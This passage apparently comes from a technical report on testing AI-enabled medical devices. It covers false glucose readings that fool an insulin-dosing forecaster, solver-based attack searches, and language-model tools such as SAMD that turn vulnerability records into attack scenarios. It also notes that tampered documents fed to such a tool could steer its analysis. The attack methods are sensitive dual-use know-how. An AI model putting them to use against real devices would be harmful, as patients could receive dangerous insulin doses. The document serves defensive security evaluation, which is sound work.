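Testers also decide how much to assume the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box test, the attacker knows the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input will move the output most. In a black-box test, the attacker cannot see inside the model. A manufacturer should probably run both, because it already has the parameters and cannot be sure they will stay secret.

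The false data need limits too, or the test will include values that any basic check would reject. The test should limit both the range of the readings and how fast they can change. Glucose levels of 90 and 400 both occur in people with diabetes, but not five minutes apart. The range also has to be chosen carefully. In one test in *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) gave false pacemaker rates of 150 to 200 beats per minute to a model that predicts whether hospital patients will die. The highest rate in their data was 130, so a simple maximum would have caught every false value.

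A useful test compares the model's performance on false data with its performance on true data and with a much simpler method's performance on the same false data. Without the second comparison, engineers cannot tell whether the model has a special weakness or is just following its input.

The last choice is what to measure. The table shows several possible outcomes of one false reading of 180. It uses the same invented patient and dosing rule as before, where the true glucose is 100, the target is 120 and each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 50. In this example, the false reading makes the model forecast 170.

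| Outcome measured | Without the attack | With the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast glucose | 100 | 170 |
| Category if the patient is fasting (high above 125) | Normal | High |
| Category after a meal (high above 180) | Normal | Normal |
| Recommended dose | 0 | 1.0 unit |
| Patient's final glucose | 100 | 50 |

An engineer who counted changes of category would record the attack as successful when the patient is fasting but not after a meal, even though the rule recommends the same 1.0 unit in both cases.

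Weighting the outcomes by severity can help, but someone has to choose the weights. In *Learning from the Good Ones*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2025) gave a weight of 64 to a forecast of high glucose when the correct forecast was low, 32 when it was normal, and 2 to a forecast of low glucose when the correct one was normal. They said specialists should ideally set these weights, but they had no access to any. Their 2026 paper instead scores an attack by how far it changes the reading. This avoids clinical guesswork, but it measures the size of the attack, not its effect on the decision.

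### An attack on a glucose forecaster

In their 2024 study, Elnawawy and colleagues attacked a model that forecasts glucose 30 or 60 minutes ahead. The model is a bidirectional LSTM (long short-term memory network), a neural network that processes a series of measurements forwards and backwards and retains information from one step to the next. They used this published model because the algorithm in Dreamed Advisor Pro, the commercial app they had in mind, is confidential.

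The data came from the 2020 part of OhioT1DM, a public dataset. That part covers six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks, with measurements about every five minutes. Each person contributed roughly 10,000 samples for training and 2,500 for testing. There were seven versions of the model, one for each patient and one trained on all six.

The simulated attacker could alter only the readings from the continuous glucose monitor. The attacker could read finger-prick results, carbohydrate intake and insulin doses on the patient's phone, but did not know the model's structure, parameters or training data. The attacker aimed to make the model forecast high glucose when the patient's glucose was normal or low.

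A program called URET (Universal Robustness Evaluation Toolkit) searched for false readings that would do this. It tried changes such as raising or replacing a value and ranked them by their effect on the model's error. A real attacker would need to query the model or have a good copy of it to search this way. Elnawawy and colleagues restricted the false readings to between 125 and 499 mg/dL for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 mg/dL after a meal. The lower limits are the thresholds for high glucose, and 499 was the highest reading in the dataset.

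Without an attack, the seven models had an average root-mean-square error (a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large misses) of about 18.3 mg/dL, and the worst model had an error of about 21 mg/dL. The attack increased the error in both the fasting and after-meal tests. The table shows how often the attack turned a normal or low case into a forecast of high glucose, for the patients with the lowest and highest rates.

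| True glucose | Patient | Fasting | After a meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Patient 2 (lowest) | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal | Patient 5 (highest) | 100.0% | 97.9% |
| Low | Patient 3 (lowest) | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low | Patient 5 (highest) | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The attack worked more often on fasting patients. Elnawawy and colleagues attribute this to the smaller change the attacker has to make, since a forecast only needs to pass 125 instead of 180.

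The differences between patients are harder to explain. In 2024, the researchers suggested that some patients' richer histories had produced sturdier models. They then tested six more patients, from the 2018 part of the dataset. In the 2025 paper, they reported instead that patients who were harder to attack tended to have a larger share of normal readings. Both explanations are plausible, but 12 patients are too few to distinguish between them. The ranking also depends on the starting glucose level. Patient 2 was the hardest to attack from normal glucose, and patient 3 from low glucose, which is the more dangerous case.

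All these attacks pushed the readings up. False low readings can also do serious harm by leading a system to withhold insulin. *Toward Trustworthy Diabetes Technologies* (Bird, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent recall of glucose sensors that read too low because of a fault. Patients had high glucose for days without knowing it, and reports described 736 severe adverse events and seven deaths. A test of the insulin system should therefore include attacks that lower the readings as well as attacks that raise them.

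### What the success rates show

A forecaster that had learned nothing could also have an attack success rate of 100%, so that rate alone does not show that a model is badly flawed. Suppose the forecaster just repeats the latest reading. In the fasting test, the attacker replaces that reading with a value above 125, and an attack succeeds if the forecast is above 125, so every attack on this forecaster would succeed. Compared with this forecaster, the learned model did rather well for patient 2, since it resisted about a third of the fasting attacks.

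*From Prediction to Practice* (Namazi and Shakeri, 2026) compared several learned models with one that repeats the last reading. In data from one clinical trial, the simple method had an average error of 27.9 mg/dL an hour ahead, and the best learned model had 22.0. Since repeating the last reading comes this close, a good model will give that reading a lot of weight, and a false reading will then distort its forecast.

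The 2024 experiment is therefore good evidence that false readings change a realistic model's forecasts, but weak evidence that machine learning makes the problem worse. A few more controls would settle this and other doubts.

| Doubt | Control |
|---|---|
| The model may just be following its input | Give the same false readings to a forecaster that repeats the last value |
| The search may not have found any learned weakness | Compare URET's readings with ordinary false readings of the same size |
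| Some normal cases may get a high forecast anyway | Count them without an attack |
| The commercial product may behave differently | Test the product, or several unrelated models |
| The wrong forecast may not harm anyone | Add the dosing software and a simulated patient |

The second control would separate false data from adversarial examples, which exploit a weakness in the model. Suppose constant false readings of 150 produce a forecast of 150, but URET finds a different pattern, with no reading above 150, that produces a forecast of 200. The extra 50 then comes from the weakness in the model.

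The third control matters because the forecaster makes errors even without an attack. Its typical error is 18 mg/dL, so a patient with a normal glucose of 120 could easily get a forecast above 125. The average error does not measure how often this happens.

Testing the product itself would probably make the largest difference. Elnawawy and colleagues note that their model resembles the one in d-Nav, which also uses an LSTM. But a product can have other defences around its model, such as a check for sudden jumps or a maximum dose. In the system described in the 2025 paper, the app calculates the dose from the forecast and the patient has to approve that dose. The experiment stopped at the forecast, so it could not show whether either step would have prevented an overdose.

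Elnawawy and colleagues also assumed the attacker's route into the system. In slides on the study, they name a published Bluetooth flaw, BLURtooth, but in the experiment they changed values in a dataset. Someone would still have to show that an attacker could alter a particular meter's readings over the air, at the right times and for long enough.

### Searching for attacks with a solver

If URET finds no false reading that changes the decision, one may still exist. In the 2026 experiments, URET kept only five candidates at a time and applied at most two changes in sequence, so an attacker who searched longer might find false readings that it missed.

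A solver can give a firmer answer about whether false inputs change the decision. In *Formal Threat Analysis of Machine Learning-Based Control Systems*, Haque, Rahman and Uluagac present SHChecker, a tool that turns the learned model and the attacker's limits into logical conditions for the solver. It analyses health-monitoring systems in which a learned classifier decides what is wrong with the patient and a learned anomaly detector checks whether the measurements are consistent with each other.

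Write S for the true measurements and S′ for the altered ones. The solver looks for values of S′ that meet all these conditions:

- The attacker alters no more than M sensors, and only those within reach.
- Each alteration is smaller than a set fraction A of the true value, so |S′ − S| / S < A.
- The classifier gives S′ the diagnosis that the attacker wants.
- The anomaly detector accepts S′ as normal for that diagnosis.

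If any input values satisfy the conditions, the solver returns them as an attack. If it reports that none exist, this proves that no attack is possible under the conditions as written, which an ordinary search cannot prove.

In an invented example, a system gives insulin when its sensor reads above 180, but rejects any reading that differs from a finger-prick test by more than 15. The sensor and the test both now read 160.

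| What the attacker can do | Highest usable sensor value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Change both by less than 10% | Just under 176 | No attack exists |
| Change only the sensor, by less than 20% | 175, or the check rejects it | No attack exists |
| Change both by less than 20% | Just under 192 | Attack found: sensor 181, finger-prick 166 |

An engineer could conclude that protecting either measurement would stop this attack, provided that someone would notice any change of 20% or more.

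A decision tree is easy to translate into conditions because it already consists of comparisons such as "is blood oxygen above 94?", so SHChecker can copy each path through the tree. For the anomaly detector, SHChecker takes the measurements two at a time and draws an outline around each cluster of normal values. To check whether a point lies inside an outline, it draws a line from the point to the right and counts the crossings; an odd number means the point is inside.

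Haque and colleagues tested false inputs on a synthetic dataset with eight sensors. In one case, the attacker wanted a patient with high cholesterol to be diagnosed with high blood pressure. Changing two measurements was enough to fool the classifier alone. The attack still worked with the anomaly detector added, but the attacker had to change four measurements, each by less than 8%.

The number of sensors an attacker had to falsify depended on the goal. Making a healthy patient appear to have high cholesterol took three sensors, and making a patient with high cholesterol appear to have excessive sweating instead took two. Some other attacks needed only one. In data from 32 patients under anaesthesia, the attacker had to falsify more than 20 of the 26 measurements to change a normal status to one particular low-oxygen alarm. These counts can help a manufacturer decide which sensors to protect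 first.

The cholesterol example also shows the danger of relying on training data to define what is normal. The patient's published blood pressure is about 76 systolic and 154 diastolic, which is impossible because systolic pressure is the peak in each heartbeat. Haque and colleagues give a diastolic pressure of 150 as an example of an irrational value. The two columns may have been swapped. Either way, the detector had learned from data that contained these numbers, so it accepted a reading that a nurse would question at once.

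SHChecker may also report no attack when one exists. It has to simplify neural networks before the solver can handle them, and Haque and colleagues acknowledge that this can hide attacks. On the anaesthesia data, simplification reduced the network's F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1, from 0.98 to 0.89. It also weakens their finding that neural networks allowed fewer attacks than decision trees, since the solver may have missed some attacks on the networks.

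Checking measurements in pairs has the opposite effect. On two of the datasets, the paired detector flagged 95% and 97% as many outliers as one that considered all the measurements together, so some attacks the solver finds might not get past the full detector. Engineers can check for this by running every attack the solver finds against the original system, but they have no similar way to recover the attacks it missed.

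SHChecker in its current form would not work on the glucose forecaster because it cannot handle anomaly detectors that track measurements over time. It also slows down as systems grow. A search with 30 measurements took a little over five minutes, but preparing the detector's rules took hours. The tool is best suited to a small system that makes each decision from one set of measurements. For the insulin system, a manufacturer could use a solver on the simple checks around the model, such as dose limits, and ordinary searches on the model itself.

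### Success against the model and against the whole system

A model can forecast glucose accurately and still be a poor guide to insulin dosing. Namazi and Shakeri changed the planned insulin, kept everything else the same, and compared the predictions of several models. When they changed the steady background insulin, six of the models got the direction of the effect right in fewer than 10% of cases, predicting instead that more insulin would raise glucose.

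The likely reason is that the models learned from patients whose pumps gave more insulin when glucose was high or rising, so more insulin went with higher glucose in the training data. The models did better with single doses. The best model got the direction right about 86% of the time, but it chose the best available dose in only 6% of cases. These results came from simulations, and the scoring may have favoured large doses because it stopped after four hours.

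This matters for the scenario in which an attacker hides a past dose from the software. The simple rule recommended a second dose. A model that has wrongly learned that insulin raises glucose might instead forecast lower glucose and recommend less insulin. Namazi and Shakeri changed future doses, not records of past ones, so their results do not prove that this would happen. But they are a good reason to test the scenario on each model before choosing a safeguard.

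To measure harm, engineers need to connect the model to something that responds to insulin. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* describes connecting insulin controllers to patient simulators, including one that the FDA accepts for testing before clinical trials. The controller gives insulin, the simulated patient's glucose changes, and the next reading reflects that change. In this set-up, an attacker has to keep the false readings believable while the patient's true glucose level falls.

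*KnowSafe* runs 882 simulations for each patient, combining three start times, three durations, seven initial glucose levels and 14 kinds of alteration. With 20 simulated patients, that makes 17,640 simulations of 12.5 hours each, or about 25 years of data. *KnowSafe* chooses the start times and durations at random, but a deliberate attacker would look for the worst moment, so a low average rate of harm would not be very reassuring.

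Bird and colleagues went further by including a real sensor. Their rig pumps glucose solution past a commercial glucose monitor, adjusting the concentration to match a simulated patient's glucose. The readings go through a smartphone to OpenAPS, an open-source insulin controller, and the resulting dose changes the simulated patient's glucose. In the attack, a custom phone app replaced the monitor's readings with higher ones. The average gap between the readings and the patient's true glucose rose from 3.6% to 18.8%, and the controller suggested more insulin.

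This is stronger evidence that false readings can affect a dose than the 2024 experiment provided, but it covers only three runs of one attack. The attack also lapsed at times, letting true readings through, and a check for sudden jumps might have detected these lapses. A test on a stored dataset leaves out this kind of detail. OpenAPS uses programmed rules rather than a learned model, so the result also supports the view that following false readings is not a weakness specific to machine learning.

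A system can also limit the harm from a model that looks like a total failure when judged on its own. *GlucOS* (2024) describes an insulin system that limits the doses an algorithm can give. In one test, the algorithm deliberately tried to give ten times the insulin needed. With the limits in place, three simulated patients still had glucose readings in the target range more than 70% of the time on average. That average does not show how low their glucose fell the rest of the time. The test also corrupted the algorithm rather than the glucose readings, and a limit that depends on those readings could fail if the readings are false.

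The difference between model and system can be just as large in a car. Suppose a sticker hides a pedestrian from the camera's detector in 90% of video frames, and the car's software stops tracking a pedestrian only after ten missed frames in a row. If frames were independent, the chance of missing any particular ten in a row would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Real frames are not independent, because the angle and the light change slowly, so the true figure could be much higher. A longer approach also allows more chances for ten misses in a row. Engineers would need to test the complete software with a moving car or a realistic simulation, and measure whether the car stops in time.

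A practitioner makes the final decision when using ABMD, the bone-density software. Testers could send altered CT scans through the same archive and gateway that a hospital uses, since compression along the way might remove small changes. Practitioners would then decide on treatment without knowing which scans were false, but with the earlier scans and medical history they normally have. The testers should count wrong reports and wrong treatment decisions separately.

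## Automating the search with vulnerability databases and language models

Each of these experiments tests an attack someone has already thought of. Finding these attacks takes much of the work, because an analyst must look for known weaknesses in every part of the system. A meter, a phone and a pump each contain wireless protocols, an operating system and software from other companies. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list is a public, fast-growing catalogue of flaws in such technologies, and each entry is called a CVE record.

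In 2024, Hallajiyan and colleagues searched the list for Wi-Fi flaws that might affect d-Nav, the insulin-dosing product, and found 593 records. They found that an analyst needs about two minutes to decide whether a record is relevant to false data injection, and another ten to write out the steps of an attack that uses it. Checking all 593 records for relevance would therefore take almost 20 hours, and Wi-Fi is only one of the technologies in the system.

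### From record keeping to searching

The first STPA programs helped analysts organize their work. XSTAMPP, from 2015, helps the user draw the control structure and links each unsafe control action to its hazards, but the user has to think of the causes. SafetyHAT offers similar help for transport, with prompts written for that industry. WebSTAMP, from 2019, also covers attacks and supplies questions for finding harmful commands and their causes. Researchers have applied it to a glucose monitor and insulin pump. SOT, a program for aircraft systems, reuses stored knowledge from earlier analyses. It is based on the method in *A STAMP-based ontology approach to support safety and security analyses* (Pereira, Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019).

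Conventional tools of this kind are still being developed. *MicroSTAMP* (Pereira, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) presents a free STPA program that a company can run on its own network, which helps keep confidential designs in-house. But the older security tools depend heavily on the user's existing knowledge of vulnerabilities. An analyst who has never heard of a particular Bluetooth flaw will not learn about it from a guiding question.

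Dharmalingam and Mitra (2024) built MedAIScout to find published attacks on the type of machine-learning model used in a medical device. The tool extracts the device's function, model type and data from a description of the device. If the manufacturer has not disclosed the model type, MedAIScout infers a likely one from similar devices. It then searches for research papers on attacks against such models. A language model separates attacks at inference time from attacks on training.

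MedAIScout found relevant attacks for four of the five FDA-approved devices in its test. Mitra and colleagues report that, for the One Drop glucose system, it found a paper in which an attacker alters mealtime glucose readings over the radio link between meter and controller. This attack closely resembles the running example. However, a paper about a similar model does not show how an attacker would reach the model under analysis.

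SAM, also from 2024, added the peripheral devices. Users fill in one questionnaire about which peripherals are compatible and another about the technologies inside them. SAM uses the answers to search the CVE list, and a language model writes an attack scenario for each flaw. SAMD, which the same group published in May 2026, replaces the questionnaires with software that reads device documents.

| Task | Older STPA software | SAM | SAMD |
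|---|---|---|---|
| Choose losses, hazards and unsafe control actions | Analyst | Analyst | Analyst |
| Draw the control structure | Analyst, with drawing aids | Analyst, from a template | Analyst |
| List the technologies | Analyst | Analyst, by questionnaire | Software |
| Find known flaws | Analyst | Software | Software, ten per technology |
| Decide which flaws matter | Analyst | Analyst | Language model |
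| Write the scenarios | Analyst, sometimes with prompts | Language model | Language model |

### How SAMD produces a scenario

The first of SAMD's three modules searches FDA summaries and user guides for seven kinds of technology: communication protocols, encryption, susceptibility to electromagnetic interference, firmware, hardware, operating systems, and outside libraries or data sources. Two programs search separately, one of them using the language model GPT-4o. SAMD deletes any term that does not appear word for word in the document, which prevents the language model from adding technologies the document never mentions. It then merges the remaining terms.

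The second module searches the CVE list for each technology and retrieves the ten newest records. GPT-4o then receives the device description and one record at a time, and answers yes or no on whether the flaw could plausibly let an attacker inject, modify or spoof data used by the machine-learning system under analysis. It is instructed to reject flaws that only disclose information or only stop something from working.

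For each flaw that remains, the third module gives GPT-4o the flaw, a description of the system, the path the data takes, and a published attack on the type of model. The instructions forbid exploit code and require the answer to follow five stages: reconnaissance, gaining access, privilege escalation (obtaining more control than the attacker started with), attack execution, and impact.

Hallajiyan and colleagues give an example of an attack on IDx-DR, software that detects diabetic eye disease. The attacker finds out which camera and image format a clinic uses, gets onto its network, and exploits a flaw in an image viewer to take control of the images. The attacker then alters the images so that IDx-DR misjudges the disease and the patient gets the wrong treatment. The manufacturer could respond by requiring proof that images are authentic or by telling clinics not to use that viewer.

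This scenario would help a designer, but an expert would need to correct it before anyone could test it. In the fourth stage, the attacker alters "the camera exposure settings in the DICOM data" (DICOM is the standard format for medical images). If that means the settings stored alongside the image, changing them would not change the image. The published attack that the scenario draws on changes the exposure of the image itself.

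### The test on five devices

Hallajiyan and colleagues applied SAMD to five FDA-cleared devices. Besides d-Nav, IDx-DR and the bone-density software ABMD, they chose KIDScore D3, which helps clinics select embryos, and Oxehealth Vital Signs, which measures pulse and breathing from video. SAMD found all 30 technologies named in the documents and retrieved 165 CVE records. GPT-4o selected 57 as relevant, and the researchers confirmed 36 of those by hand, a precision of 63.2%.

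They then generated one scenario for each confirmed record. Two newer language models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the results, and a scenario counted as correct only if both accepted every step. The reported accuracy is 95.3%. The last column below gives the number of scenarios for each device, calculated from the percentages.

| Device | Technologies | Records selected | Records confirmed | Scenarios judged correct |
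|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-Nav | 10 | 9 | 4 | 4 |
| ABMD | 2 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| IDx-DR | 11 | 22 | 17 | 13 |
| KIDScore D3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Oxehealth Vital Signs | 5 | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 57 | 36 | 32 |

The 95.3% is an average over devices, so KIDScore's single scenario counts as much as IDx-DR's 17 combined. Weighting every scenario equally gives 32 out of 36, or 89%.

Even the 89% figure overstates how well SAMD would perform for someone who didn't check its output, because the researchers removed the 21 irrelevant records by hand before the last module ran. Without that step, an analyst would have received 57 scenarios, of which at most 32, or 56%, would have been both relevant and judged correct. For d-Nav, the only one of the five that operates without a practitioner's direct involvement, the figure would have been four out of nine.

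It is harder to tell how many relevant flaws GPT-4o rejected. The researchers checked a random 22 of the 108 rejected records, found no mistakes, and reported 100% recall in the sample. But if GPT-4o had wrongly rejected 12 of the 108, the sample would still have had about a 5% chance of including none of them. SAMD could therefore have found only 36 of 48 relevant flaws, or 75%, among the records it retrieved. At two minutes a record, checking the other 86 would have taken under three hours.

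### What the search leaves out

SAMD's perfect score for finding technologies depends on what manufacturers disclose. The documents for ABMD and KIDScore listed only two technologies each, and none of the five devices' documents covered electromagnetic interference. Hallajiyan and colleagues reply that a manufacturer could supply fuller specifications. That answer works for manufacturers, but an independent analyst usually has only the public documents.

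Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2026), in *From Incomplete Architecture to Quantified Risk*, try to fill such gaps with ASTRAL, a tool that uses a language model to reconstruct a system's design from partial diagrams and supporting information. Their running example is a 2024 attack that cut off heating to more than 600 apartment buildings in Ukraine for two days. Public reports of the attack left out details such as the device makers and the firewall rules. The 14 security practitioners who assessed ASTRAL found it useful and reliable, but their opinions do not show that the reconstructed designs were correct. In an analysis of the insulin system, analysts should ask the manufacturer to confirm any part that a language model inferred before they treat it as fact.

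The limit of ten records per technology is a more avoidable problem. Ten records would be less than 2% of the 593 that SAM found for Wi-Fi. Of the 36 confirmed flaws, 35 dated from 2025, mostly because the search retrieved the newest ones first. Older flaws can matter just as much in medicine, where a camera may come with a computer that runs Windows 7. At the five seconds per record that Hallajiyan and colleagues estimate, SAMD could check all 593 in about 50 minutes.

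Keyword searches also find flaws that have little to do with the device. SAM's search for "Ethernet" returned results that included a flaw in the Linux driver for an old type of laptop network card. SAM's developers used it in a scenario about the link between a hospital's CT scanner and its image archive. GPT-4o wrote ten fluent steps but did not include a check that the scanner contained such a card. SAMD's yes-or-no filter should catch more of these mismatches, but the same flaw reappears among the samples its developers used to choose a language model. Another sample pairs Linux with CVE-2019-0708, a flaw in Windows.

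The filter's instructions can also exclude flaws that matter. The Wi-Fi flaw in SAM's scenario for d-Nav discloses a network's password, which an attacker could use to get onto the network and alter glucose readings. Read strictly, SAMD's rule against flaws that only disclose information would exclude this flaw. The rule also excludes flaws that only block data, but a patient whose readings never arrive may get no insulin. The rule suits a narrow search for false data, so an analyst who wants to cover every unsafe dose needs a second search with different instructions.

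SAM's questionnaire had a section on human interaction, including who enters data and whether anything checks it, but SAMD's seven categories leave this out. A relative who types a false reading into the phone exploits no published flaw, so a search of the CVE list would not reveal that scenario. SAMD also handles one flaw at a time, so it would miss the combinations of weaknesses that an attack tree can show.

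### How much time it saves

Hallajiyan and colleagues give formulas for the time an analysis takes, where x is the number of CVE records and y is the number that are relevant:

manual time = 2x + 10y minutes

SAMD's time = 5x + 12y seconds

For IDx-DR, x = 54 and y = 22, which gives a manual time of 328 minutes, or about five and a half hours, and a SAMD time of 534 seconds, or about nine minutes. However, the reported SAMD time is approximately three minutes. The measured time was 192 seconds, close to the 204 seconds the formula gives for writing 17 scenarios. The measurement may therefore have left out the filtering, or the software may have processed several records at once.

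Whether SAMD takes three minutes or nine makes little practical difference, because a person still has to check the results. Suppose an analyst spends two minutes on each of the 22 selected records and, as a guess, five minutes on each of the 17 scenarios that remain. With nine minutes for SAMD, the total is 9 + 44 + 85 = 138 minutes. An analyst working by hand would have found 17 relevant records instead of 22 and taken 108 + 170 = 278 minutes. On these assumptions, SAMD about halves the time. Checking the 32 rejected records as well would add about an hour, and the filter would then save no time because a person would have read every record.

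### Language models as judges

The 89% is more credible than it would be with a single judge, because two judges had to accept every step. But the judges assessed written scenarios, so they could check whether a scenario was consistent with the system description and the CVE record, but not whether a particular clinic had the vulnerable viewer. Hallajiyan and colleagues cite earlier research to support the claim that such judges perform about as well as people. They do not report a comparison with human verdicts on these 36 scenarios.

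Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, were more cautious with their own STPA tool. They used a language model as a judge only to cross-check a scanner that searches the text for set patterns. The two had a kappa score of 0.39, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each had said yes half the time, they would have agreed in about 70% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. Some of the disagreement could come from the scanner, which matches wording and not meaning. Still, a company that wants to rely on a language-model judge should first compare its verdicts with an expert's on a few dozen scenarios.

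SAMD's judges may have accepted a mistake in the d-Nav scenarios. MedAIScout identified model inversion, which extracts private information from a model, as a relevant attack on d-Nav. But in a scenario that SAM produced with the language model Llama 3, the attacker uses "model inversion" to make d-Nav predict the wrong dose. That is a different kind of attack, and a defence against model inversion, such as limiting how often someone can query the model, would not stop it.

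Mitra and colleagues later used "model inversion" more sensibly, for what the attacker learns about the patient before injecting false readings. Even so, their table of steps puts model inversion after the data tampering, as the step where the attacker calculates the false value. The SAMD paper again gives model inversion as the attack for d-Nav. The judges accepted all four d-Nav scenarios, but they were asked to check consistency with the device and the flaw, so they might well have accepted an attack with the wrong name.

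A false reading misleads even an accurate model, so the attacker in these scenarios does not need a special attack on the model. The attacks that SAMD used for the other four devices mostly alter images to fool a model. This may lead an analyst to overlook simpler false data, such as a genuine scan from another patient.

### Old models and newer ones

The SAMD paper's comparison of GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 probably dates from the work in Hallajiyan's December 2024 thesis, *System-theoretic process analysis for security for AI/ML-enabled medical devices*, which applied SAM to the same five devices with three language models. All three models in the paper were released in 2024 or earlier, and the comparison uses flaws from 2019 to 2024, whereas nearly all the confirmed flaws are from 2025.

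GPT-4o had the highest score in that comparison, with 96.2% of its steps correct, followed by GPT-4 with 94.4% and Llama 3 with 93.6%. With only five scenarios, these differences are too small to matter much. Scoring individual steps also makes the scenarios look more accurate than they are. If each of five steps independently has a 96.2% chance of being correct, all five are correct only 82% of the time (0.962⁵).

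Newer models would probably do better. Tetteh and colleagues had their tool analyse its own design and counted how many of eight principles for governing such tools it identified. It identified all eight with a pair of models that included Claude Opus 4.8, and three with a weaker pair. SAMD works with any language model, so its test would be easy to repeat with recent ones. A better model might reject more irrelevant flaws, but it could not assess flaws the search never retrieved.

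### Filling in the rest of the analysis

Other researchers use language models for the parts of STPA that SAMD leaves to the analyst. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes free software that helps engineers complete an analysis and track the links within it. The researchers tested it on real STPA models and report high accuracy.

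Hong and colleagues used GPT-4o to find hazards for their trail-recommendation app, and it analysed all 145 losses in a few minutes for under two dollars. It suggested 10 to 15 safeguards for each hazard, which would come to at least 500 for the 50 hazards that remained after merging. The researchers explored safeguards for only three hazards. Generating ideas took so little time and money that choosing among them became the main task, and Hong and colleagues say that developers remain crucial for judging relevance and importance.

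Tetteh and colleagues address a different weakness, that a language model may skip part of a repetitive task. Their software creates a blank entry for every combination of a control action and the four ways it can be unsafe. The language model has to fill in each entry or explain why it does not apply. The insulin system's control structure has four control actions, so the software would create 16 entries. This is a sensible division of labour, but the language model also draws the control structure, and if it omits the practitioner, the software will not create four of those entries.

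They also compare the results of different models, so that an engineer can see where the models disagree. Their first version matched items by their labels and reported total disagreement when two models used different names for the same controller. The next version divided the number of words two items share by the number of distinct words across the two, and counted a score of at least 0.4 as a match. This still misses paraphrases such as "App recommends excessive insulin dose" and "software suggests unneeded insulin", which share one word out of eight and score 0.125. A method based on meaning raised the match rate by 43 to 61 percentage points. A company that counts disagreements between models therefore needs to check that they aren't just differences in wording.

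Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to the tools themselves to find out how they fail. The failures include citing a safety standard that does not exist, writing a requirement too vague to test, and keeping no record of which model produced a result. Their software logs every request. If its automatic checks show errors, it will not produce a PDF or email the report unless an engineer gives a written reason.

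One hazard on their list is a tampered system description that steers the analysis. SAMD could have the same problem, because it feeds device documents and CVE records from outside contributors to a language model. Someone who could alter that text might hide a flaw from the analyst, and the alteration would itself be a false data injection attack on SAMD.

### How language models compare with experts

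Studies of language models for ordinary threat modelling reach different conclusions, partly because they measure success differently. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) compared ThreMoLIA, their own tool based on GPT-5, with Microsoft's Threat Modeling Tool, which applies fixed STRIDE rules to a diagram. They tested both on two applications deliberately built with 70 known vulnerabilities. ThreMoLIA's best results covered 65 of these, and Microsoft's tool covered 39. ThreMoLIA's best runs also found all ten vulnerabilities in a customer-support AI, while Microsoft's tool found none.

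ThreMoLIA's best result for the larger application combined two runs that used extra documents. With less documentation, it covered 53 of the 70 threats, which narrows the gap but still leaves it well ahead. Adamov and colleagues did not penalise either tool for irrelevant threats, so a tool could improve its score by listing more of them. SAMD's test has the opposite weakness, because its researchers checked everything it selected but only a fifth of what it rejected.

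*A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025) examined 56 threat models that six tools produced for two systems that use biometric authentication. The tools were particularly poor at finding the threats that experts had found. The choice of prompt affected the results about as much as the model's reasoning ability did, so a newer model is unlikely to make up for a careless prompt.

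*Extracting Threats from System Descriptions with LLMs* describes a similar test on 24 systems with 745 known threats. The language models, which included o1 and o3, produced threat models quickly and suggested some plausible threats missing from the reference list, but their work lacked an expert's depth and reliability. The newer model may partly explain why these results differ from those of Adamov and colleagues, but the task probably matters too, because matching an expert's reasoning about a whole system is harder than mentioning a known flaw somewhere in a long list.

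Expert lists are imperfect too, because experts disagree and overlook things. Grofsky compared more than 8,000 threats generated by a tool called AegisShield with 243 threats from 15 published case studies, and found them similar in meaning. AegisShield also matched 85.4% of its threats to techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of real attackers' methods. These results show that the output reads like threat modelling and uses recognised categories, but not how many of the threats an engineer should act on.

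*Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026) reports that language models gave answers with no valid STRIDE category, cited references that did not exist, and gave explanations that contradicted the chosen category. It concludes that the tested models should not be used on their own for threat modelling. Software can easily reject an answer without a valid category, but noticing that an explanation contradicts the category usually takes a person or another language model.

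### Using a reviewer's time

SAMD's test gives the clearest measure of what human review adds, since people removed 21 of the 57 records that GPT-4o had selected. A security engineer could do that part of the review, but a clinician would be more useful for the last stage of each scenario, where the language model describes the effect on the patient. A description such as "The patient receives the wrong dose" is too vague to test, and a clinician could specify how large an error would be dangerous and when.

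None of this shows whether analysts find more attacks with such a tool than without it. Reading a long, fluent list first might prompt them to think of further attacks or persuade them that the search is finished. An experiment could test this by asking two groups of analysts to examine the same insulin system, which has known flaws, and giving only one group the tool. Until someone runs it, a cautious team could have its analysts write down their own scenarios before reading the tool's, which would also reveal what the tool missed.

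## Ranking the scenarios and choosing safeguards

A company that combines its own scenarios with those from a tool may have hundreds of them, too many for a small team to address one at a time. But many will need the same fix. For example, twenty flaws in wireless software might all let someone alter a reading on its way from the meter to the phone. An analyst can therefore group scenarios by the harmful dose they cause and the point where the false data enters. The team then has to decide which groups to address first.

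Most ranking methods combine how likely an attack is with how much damage it would do. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling*, an older guide for software developers, adds that a team may leave a threat alone if a fix would cost too much for the risk involved. For a device that can kill, the damage is fairly easy to judge, but the likelihood is harder. The methods differ mainly in what they use in place of likelihood.

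### DREAD

DREAD began at Microsoft as a way to prioritise security bugs. The analyst rates damage potential, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, each from 0 to 10. The University of Wisconsin-Madison's *Microsoft DREAD Threat Classification* (2026) adds up the five ratings. Some teams instead average them and fix everything above a set level, such as 6.5.

The table shows DREAD ratings for two flaws in the insulin system. One lets someone nearby alter readings on the wireless link, and the other lets a malicious app on the phone read meal times and past doses. The ratings are illustrative but use values from the Wisconsin scales.

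| | Alter readings on the link | Read data on the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Damage potential | 8 | 5 |
| Reproducibility | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Exploitability | 5 | 5 |
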